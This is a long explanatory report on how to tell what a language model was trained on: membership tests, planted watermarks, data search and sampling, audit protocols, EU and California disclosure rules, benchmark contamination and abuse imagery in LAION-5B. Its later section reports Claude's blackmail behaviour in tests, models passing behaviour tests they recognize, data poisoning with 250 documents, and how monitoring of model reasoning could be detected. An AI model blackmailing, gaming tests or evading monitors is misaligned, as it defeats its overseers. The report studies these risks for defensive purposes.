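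The test doesn't need a retrained model because the probability comes from his random choice of string. A model may score a few of the strings unusually high, but he is unlikely to have picked one of those.

The p-value is valid only if the author chose at random, and a sceptic may suspect that he looked at the rankings first. To address this, he could deposit the list and his choice with a third party before publishing. He must also count every test he runs. If 1,000 authors each test a model that trained on none of their pages, about one will get p = 0.001 by luck.

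The authors of a canary string such as BIG-bench's would need a set of equally likely alternatives to calculate a p-value in this way.

A valid test can still miss most of what it looks for. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sequences, called traps, in books used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Short and medium-length traps were undetectable even when repeated 100 times in a book. Traps of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times, reached an AUC of 0.748. Traps to which a reference model assigned low probability were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8.

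Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens to a book, roughly doubling the length of the average book in the collection. Even then, an AUC of 0.75 means that, on average, a quarter of the unplanted candidates outrank the planted one. In a list of 1,000 candidates, the trap would typically rank around 250th, giving a p-value of 0.25.

A publisher could combine the results from many books. If 20 independent traps ranked 250th on average, the combined p-value would be below 0.0001. But a blogger with a few dozen short posts has little room for this much hidden text.

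Larger models may need fewer repetitions. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, for long random-looking codes that happened to be in its training data. The test reliably detected codes that occurred at least 90 times. The paper also found that a larger training set weakens the signal, but planted sequences stay detectable if the model grows as well.

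Repeating the same trap sequence also makes it easy to remove, because developers delete duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps that vary slightly from copy to copy, but concedes that a determined developer could still remove them.

Ranking strings by loss requires the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts instead, so an author can check for them by asking the model ordinary questions. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) rewrites a data set so that secretly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then looks for those pairs in the model's output.

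Unlike hidden code, an invented fact may mislead readers, who could repeat it elsewhere. The model could then learn it without seeing the original page.

None of these methods helps with text that crawlers have already collected. The virologist can protect next year's posts, but he can't add a string to the copy that CCBot saved in 2023.

### When a model recites the text

Old text can still give itself away if the model reproduces it word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, in which the real text competes with everything else the model could plausibly have written. The chance of a false alarm is then roughly

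number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If each token in a 50-token passage had only two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about 10¹⁵. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the exact passage from a model that had never seen it.

Real continuations aren't equally likely, so the number is only a guide, but it shows why a recitation is more convincing when the passage is long and hard to predict and the prompt doesn't give it away. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that doesn't prove it was trained on a particular text. The closed-model test by Cui and colleagues was similarly weak because its prompt listed words from the answer. The tester also has to turn off web search.

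A summary is much weaker evidence than a recitation. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from encyclopedia articles and reviews.

A model's failure to recite a text is very weak evidence that it didn't train on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test most confidently identified as one model's training data. The model had trained on 713 of them. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest of the 713, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting those next 50 tokens.

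That model was small, and larger ones memorize more, but developers also train models not to recite memorized text. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 distinguished well between protected and public text when asked to reproduce it, and sometimes withheld more than they had to. A refusal may therefore result from this later training and be no evidence of whether the text was in the data.

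### What a negative result is worth

A long passage recited by the model can refute the third of the five claims, that no exact or near copy of the material is in the data. So can a test for a planted string that gives a very low p-value. Neither result fully refutes the second claim, that no document came from the excluded address, because the copy may have come from a mirror. Finding a string that was hidden in the page's code comes closer to refuting the second claim, since someone who quotes a paragraph won't copy the hidden string.

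Confirming that a document was excluded is much harder. Suppose the virologist thinks there is a 50% chance that his notes were in the training data, and he somehow has access to Banaei and colleagues' test with its nearly perfect reference model. The test flags 3.8% of training documents and 1% of unseen ones. If it flags his notes, the probability rises to 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.01) = 79%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) = 49.3%.

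A collection test can be more informative. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting a collection that was used and a 5% risk of a false alarm, a negative result lowers the probability that the collection was used from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) = 17%. A large publisher with good comparison texts could therefore get some reassurance that a developer didn't use its whole archive, but it would still have little reason to think that no article had slipped through.

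Rewording makes a negative result even weaker evidence that a text was excluded. When Duan and colleagues changed a small share of the words in training texts, the tests classed the altered versions as unseen, often with higher confidence than texts that really were unseen. If a developer trained on a paraphrase of the virologist's notes, a test of his original wording could easily be negative.

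## Inspecting the data and the training record

Tests on a finished model rarely settle whether a particular document was in its training data. Developers can check directly by searching their own data, and anyone can do the same for the few models whose training sets are public.

### Searching the full text

A training set of several trillion tokens is too large to scan for every query, so search tools index it first. One such index, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the entries begin with "cat", "mat", "on", "sat", "the cat" and "the mat". The two occurrences of "the" are next to each other, so a program can find all occurrences of a phrase by repeatedly halving the list. For a trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps.

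*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that handles a trillion tokens and phrases of any length. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to trace a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. It finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them.

Suppose the virologist's notes include an unusual sentence of 20 words. If a search finds it, the sentence is in the data, and nobody has to estimate a false-alarm rate. The search also shows which document contains the sentence, and if the developer kept the source addresses, the virologist can learn whether the text came from his blog, a mirror or a forum. He could not reliably learn this from any test of the model's behaviour. If the search finds nothing, the model did not train on that exact sentence, provided that the index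 covers all the training data, including the chats and model-written text used in later stages.

The search fails if the copy differs by a single word. If someone changes one word in 20 at random, a given 20-word passage has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving intact. A seven-word run survives 70% of the time, so it helps to search for many short runs. But short runs also turn up in unrelated text, as they did in the held-out Wikipedia articles in the Pile.

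Code shows the problem clearly, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. The new names broke the long matches into short fragments that many other programs share.

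Exact search can therefore disprove the third of the five claims, that the data contains no exact or near copy, but it can confirm only that there are no exact copies. It helps little with the fourth claim, that no document states the content in any wording.

### Reading a random sample

Nobody can read billions of documents to check the fourth claim, but an auditor can read a random sample. If a share p of the documents are targets, the chance that n random documents include none is

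(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the sample is clean, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n.

Suppose the training set has 15 billion documents and the auditor finds no targets in a sample of 1,000,000. The bound is

15,000,000,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 45,000 documents

The data may contain no targets, but the sample can't rule out as many as 45,000. As few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. To lower the bound to that number, the auditor would need to sample 180 million documents and find no targets among them. At one minute per document, this would take 1,500 people a year.

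This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every target. If the reviewer's recall is r, the sample shows only that the share of recognizable targets, p × r, is below 3/n, so the bound on p rises to 3/(nr).

| Clean samples | Targets that could remain, with perfect recall | With 80% recall | With 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 450,000 | 562,500 | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 56,250 | 90,000 |
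| 180,000,000 | 250 | About 310 | 500 |

Even these figures can be too optimistic, because recall varies between kinds of text. A reviewer who reads only English will miss every Portuguese translation of the virologist's notes, so any number of them could remain in the data even if the reviewer finds none in a sample, however large.

A classifier could easily review 180 million documents, but it will find nothing if the developer has already used the same classifier at the same threshold to filter the data, because the filter will have removed every document the classifier would flag. The review method therefore has to be better than the filter, or at least different from it.

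An auditor might also sample suspicious documents more heavily, which is a good way to find leaks but weakens the guarantee for everything else. Suppose the auditor takes half of the million samples from the most suspicious 1% of the set and half from the remaining 99%. If all are clean, the bound for the suspicious part falls to 900 documents, while the bound for the rest rises to about 89,000.

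Sampling is much more useful when a developer can tolerate some leakage. If a perfect reviewer finds no targets in a million sampled documents, targets make up at most three in a million of the whole, which is probably good enough for spam. The auditor, not the developer, should choose the documents and should draw them from the final training mixture, since a sample of the raw data would not cover text added later.

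### Checking that the data shown are the data used

Search and sampling both assume that the auditor has the real training set. A dishonest developer could hand over a cleaned copy. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check that a particular data set really produced a particular model:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every document. It combines these hashes with a random number into a single seed.
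2. The seed determines the model's starting weights (its parameters before training) and the order of the documents.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks it against the starting weights and the order.
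6. For each stretch between two checkpoints, the auditor tests whether the model memorized a sample of the documents listed for that stretch.
7. The auditor retrains a few stretches and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

Changing one character in one document changes the seed, which changes the order of all the documents. A developer therefore cannot finish a run and then invent a cleaner list of documents that leads to the same weights. Reflection fixed Beam's entire training sequence in advance, so this kind of record-keeping is feasible for a large model.

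The memorization test relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues observed in several small models. A model's advantage on a text peaks just after it has trained on that text, then gradually fades. They measure

memorization = average loss on held-out documents − loss on the listed document

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. The auditor can also use the sizes of the jumps to estimate the largest share of the listed documents that the developer could have skipped. Suppose the auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out documents have smaller jumps. If the developer had skipped every listed document, about 10% of those would fall below the threshold too. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the listed documents.

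When the auditor samples 1% of the documents, these tests add about 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run. Retraining costs extra.

The researchers then tried to cheat their own protocol, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which would let a developer hide the data used early in the second run. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints had not memorized the documents listed before it. Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump also failed, because those checkpoints had not memorized their listed documents.

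A developer who trains on everything listed plus something unlisted is harder to catch. The memorization test can't detect this, because the auditor doesn't know which unlisted documents to try. Retraining on only the listed documents can, because it will produce different weights. But hardware introduces small random differences even between runs on the same data, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatch and can miss a small addition.

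In one trial, Choi and colleagues added code equal to 5% of a single stretch, or roughly 25 million tokens. They detected the addition both from an unusually large change in the weights and by retraining the stretch. By comparison, the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model totaled only about 0.4 million tokens. Choi and colleagues concede that their protocol misses modest additions to a few stretches and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

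The result also depends on which stretches the auditor retrains. If 50 of 100 stretches contain enough unlisted text to detect, an auditor who retrains five at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one stretch does, the chance is 5%, unless a jump in the weights shows the auditor which stretch to retrain.

The protocol therefore provides fairly good evidence that the developer used the listed data, but much weaker evidence that it used nothing else. A claim to have excluded something depends on the second kind of evidence. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training text doesn't exist in advance. To use the protocol, the auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's most valuable secrets.

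A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a model was trained only on the documents its developer declared. The developer would commit to the hashes of those documents, then prove that running the training code on them from the agreed starting weights produces the released weights. An auditor could check the proof without repeating the training, and some kinds of proof would also keep the data secret. However, constructing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, and Choi and colleagues rejected this approach in 2023 as impractically slow.

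Secure hardware costs less. Some processors can sign a record of the program they ran, and that program can log the hash of every document it reads. The auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the signing key can forge records. The records also have to cover the whole run, or the developer could do some of the training on other machines. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, mainly to keep the data confidential.

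Proofs of this kind don't show what the documents contain. A paraphrase of the virologist's notes would have its own hash and could appear openly on the list. The auditor would know for certain which 15 billion documents the model trained on, but would still have to search and sample them.

### What the EU requires developers to publish

The law requires much less than this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers must disclose under the AI Act. The required detail varies by source because the Act calls for a summary and the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets.

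| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public data sets | Name and link for each large set, meaning more than 3% of the public data of that type |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private data sets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
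| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that wrote it, with a description of those not on the market |

Providers can report the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle one running from one billion to ten trillion tokens. They don't have to reveal how they mixed their sources or list individual works.

The domain list is the most specific item, but even a complete one would be of little help to the virologist. If a company's crawler had gathered usable text from 36 million domains, as many as the December 2025 Common Crawl contains, the list would include 3.6 million of them. A blog with a few dozen posts would probably be among the 32.4 million left out, so its absence wouldn't show that the crawler had skipped it. The list also doesn't cover pages obtained through Common Crawl, which counts as a public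 data set. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped and used content from an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a model trained on a specific work, such as the blog.

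A publisher that wants to sue therefore has to find its own evidence. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026), an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, and therefore inadmissible. The Court doesn't have to follow his opinion, which is dated November 3, 2026.

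### What developers have published so far

The duty to publish summaries of training content took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Open Future, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, suggested that companies were buying time while each waited for another to go first, and suspected that they were reluctant to admit how similar their data is.

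Many companies published their summaries once enforcement began. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which tracks the summaries, counted 39 and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It gave mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires this. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and readers could not check that allegation from Anthropic's summary.

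Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which crawls they had used, so an outsider couldn't look up the pages. Mistral did not name its crawler. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Google covered families of models with one document. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often showed real differences.

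Providers should have listed the missing domains, even though the template asks only for a summary and the AI Accountability Lab's view of how much detail the law demands is its own. If providers filled in the template properly, a large publisher could at least learn whether its site was a major source for a company's crawler.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies included developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can face a fine if it ignores that one too.

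The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel. It may matter more for training data than the summaries do, because an employee can know about a source that no public document mentions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to follow the requests with evaluations and fines. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare. Their examples were computing power and test results, but the same argument applies to training data.

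### California's summaries and American audits

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish training data summaries since January 1, 2026. The summaries must cover the sources of the data, how and when the developer collected it, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, according to ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency*. The law may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model (Goodwin, 2026).

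The summaries need only be "high-level", a term the law doesn't define, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes. The law firm Davis+Gilbert adds that the law sets no specific penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published summaries by the deadline. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and well short of details about particular data sets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings may find a source and a collection period to look into, but that the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

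xAI, which makes Grok, sued over even this law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. Sokhansanj considers the law modest but the case important, because other companies could use the same arguments against stricter transparency rules. A law that let auditors inspect the data in confidence might be easier to defend against the trade-secret argument than one requiring publication.

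AB 2013 doesn't create such an audit. Other audits are planned in the United States, but it is unclear whether they will cover training data. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If these auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety policies, they will have a reason to inspect the training data only where the company has made promises about it in those policies.

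## What depends on knowing the training data

A developer's incomplete knowledge of its training data matters more for some purposes than for others. A publisher that has refused to let its work be used for training may be content with the first or second of the five claims. Most other purposes require a stronger claim than developers can usually support.

| Purpose | Claim it needs | What developers can usually support |
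|---|---|---|
| Respecting an owner's refusal | 1 or 2: the crawler obeyed, or nothing came from the address | 1 for their own crawlers, 2 if they kept source records |
| Valid test scores | 4: no document states the questions in any wording | Part of 3: they searched for close copies and removed them |
| Keeping bad habits out of a model | 5, applied to behaviour as well as knowledge | Removal of documents that contain listed words |
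| No illegal images | 3: no copy | No copy of an image already on a list |
| No personal data | 4 | Removal of the details that a filter recognizes |
| Releasing a model without dangerous knowledge | 5: the model has not learned the content | Low scores on particular tests |

### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and its score should show how well a model handles questions it has not seen. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, but 95% of those that were in its training data. If a fifth of the benchmark leaked, the model scores

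0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for shared runs of words, as Reflection does. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that rewording easily defeats this search. They had a language model reword each test question until an overlap check no longer flagged it, then trained other models on the reworded questions. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

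That was a worst case, since the models trained on a reworded version of the whole test, 16 times for MMLU. But Yang and colleagues also found accidental leaks. Samples of two public training sets contained versions of 8 to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A data set written by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems, though apparently nobody had set out to copy the test.

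*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports the most thorough recent measurement, a search by meaning through the open training data of Olmo 3. The researchers used one model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a second model to judge the closest matches. They searched all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data. They still found equivalents of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard method would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

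The MBPP figure is less serious than it seems, because the study counts any training example that teaches the same solution as an MBPP exercise. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned some programming that is useful elsewhere.

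The results for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, are more worrying. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, including the half it had not seen in any form. Its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but that score was so close to chance that we can conclude little from it.

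In a more realistic trial, the 10,000 training examples included four reworded versions of each of 125 puzzles. This matched the rate the study estimated for MBPP exercises in the Olmo 3 data. Three models trained on these examples scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen puzzles than the same models trained without the reworded versions. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the version trained without them got worse during training.

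If this holds for other benchmarks, even claim 4 isn't quite enough. A developer could show that no document states a particular question, but the model's score could still be inflated because the model trained on similar ones. Dropping the leaked questions from the score wouldn't fix this either.

Exact copies also get through. Olmo 3's developers ran a decontamination check, but one of their reinforcement learning data sets still contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which they reported results. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data is public, and the developers have since corrected it.

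*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a current version of the overlap check. The developers scanned all their data for matches with 208 benchmarks, starting from shared runs of eight tokens. They removed 88,625 documents, but only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so anyone who runs one of the others may be testing the models on questions that were in their training data. The developers acknowledge that the check misses paraphrases and translations. This is a large gap for these models because about 10 trillion of their training tokens are synthetic, and the public data sets used in training contain a lot of rephrased and translated web text.

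The check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) comes closer to claim 4. It shortlists similar pairs of training samples and test questions, and a language model then checks each pair for a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a leaked method. The model flagged about 3% of the pairs as severe contamination. The developers tested the check on contamination they had created themselves, which may be easier to detect than natural contamination.

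Leaks may do less harm to rankings than to scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models did on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. A model that has memorized the originals should do worse on the reworded ones. The models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places.

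These were models from 2024 and earlier, and the method would miss a gain that extends to every question of the same kind, as in the MuSR experiment. Inflation that affects all models equally is harmless for comparing models, but it can mislead a developer who uses a score to decide whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024, and most leading developers reported scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores and advised others to stop as well.

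One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task prompting GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details from memory. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. In one, the prompt to GPT-5.2 mentioned that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess the fix from that. In a stronger example, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while working on the task and linked it to the correct release of Django, a framework for building websites.

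The other reason was that many tasks were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that accept only one of several correct solutions. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

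To support claim 4 for this benchmark, a developer would have to remove the later code of all 12 projects, their release notes and most online discussion of both. The resulting model would be worse at the work the benchmark is meant to measure, so replacing the benchmark makes more sense than cleaning the data.

### Private and freshly written tests

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Its probes found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model recited a complete fix. But in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of them,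 either because the tests were too lenient or because their solutions met the unstated requirements through memorization or guesswork.

OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. In its GDPval, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is expensive. If the questions have never been online, a developer can support claim 3 without searching its training data. But outsiders can't check the questions, and the audits of both SWE-bench versions show that an unchecked test can contain many faults. Anyone who runs a private test on a hosted model sends the questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to train on them.

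Yang and colleagues recommend fresh exams that are used once, like programming contests. A question written after training ended can't have been in the data, and that argument is simpler and more convincing than any search of the data. A new question may still repeat an old idea, as many contest problems seem to. Because each exam is new, comparing this year's model with last year's requires running the old model on the new exam.

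*Soft Contamination* suggests reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one, which takes little extra work. If a model improves on only one of them, it has probably learned that benchmark more than the subject.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

The web contains many stories about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, as well as research papers about how real systems might do so. A language model might behave like the AIs in its training text if a user tells it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers and users intend.

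In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea during pretraining. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other text from the same collection. The remaining two used the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the responsible action in the other's.

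The researchers then asked each model what it would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. Some situations came from articles that the synthetic documents were also based on, and others came from a textbook that was not used for those documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from the textbook |
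|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of responsible AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the filter removed nine times as much text as the researchers added. Combining the two did about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding examples worked better because the filtered data contained hardly anything about AIs in situations where they could do harm, while many of the added documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

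A model that picked at random would choose the harmful option 50% of the time. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time and the model with bad examples 51%, so both may mostly have lacked a consistent preference. The experiment is better evidence that text can teach a model to give good answers than that the web had taught the ordinary model to give bad ones.

Some of the difference remained after later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the last tenth of training, so trying the method takes little compute. The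 good examples lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Sceptics had already argued that later training matters more than web text. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about an AI that turns against its developers, pointed out in 2025 that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, despite all the science fiction in its training data. The group also cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents about Claude cheating on tasks. This made Claude cheat more, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. If web text did turn out to matter, the group would rather developers filtered or balanced their data than people stopped writing about the risks.

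In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about responsible AIs, another on as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither, then trained all three on mathematical and coding problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the first two models mostly behaved alike. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score.

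This is fairly strong evidence against expecting much from these particular documents. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, because OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of them, added them late, and left out the safety training that a public model would get.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a very small amount of later training can override such documents. They used an invented setting in which a model chooses ships for trade routes, either by following a charter or by maximizing profit. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on examples that fitted both motives, a model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter as much as before in conversation. The setting has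 nothing to do with AI misbehaviour, which avoids interference from the models' earlier training data but makes the result harder to apply to safety.

There is some evidence on the other side. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules a developer wants its model to follow. Two models with identical later training adopted different values depending on which rules their documents discussed, and the method substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests with AI agents. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind Tice and colleagues' experiment, says leading laboratories now use similar methods.

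Anthropic has also blamed web text for a real model's behaviour. According to The Next Web (2026), the company's researchers believe that Claude resorted to blackmail in tests because of "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a hypothesis, and in October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented it as proven. Later models behaved much better in the blackmail test, but their pretraining data may have included descriptions of it. A model that recognizes the test could pass without being any safer, so benchmark contamination is a problem for tests of behaviour too.

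On this evidence, developers have little reason to remove all discussion of AI. Filtering makes more sense for narrow technical material. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect that monitoring. Even if developers filter such material, they still have to test the model to find out which habits it learned.

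### Illegal images and personal data

The law makes no allowance for even a low rate of child sexual abuse material, so a developer needs the strictest form of claim 3, that the training data contain not a single copy. LAION-5B, a table of more than five billion image links used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, shows how far a large data set can be from meeting that standard. LAION had tried to filter out illegal images, but in a reply on its chat server, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, someone admitted that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

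*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports the results of a Stanford audit of the LAION-5B dataset. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) gives a total of more than 1,000 and adds that the auditors checked only a subset of the files. The smaller figure probably counts only images already in databases of known material.

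Most American institutions aren't legally allowed to view such images, so the auditors couldn't look at a random sample. They relied largely on perceptual hashing, a kind of hash-matching that recognizes a known image even after small changes. This works well for images that investigators have already found, but it can't match one that nobody has reported, so a clean result is evidence only that the data contains no known images.

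LAION withdrew the data set after the audit. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from child-protection organizations. This helps anyone who starts from the new version but doesn't change copies people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full data set certainly possessed abuse material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The Stanford group urged people with derived data sets to delete them or have them cleaned and, according to Fortune (2023), wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

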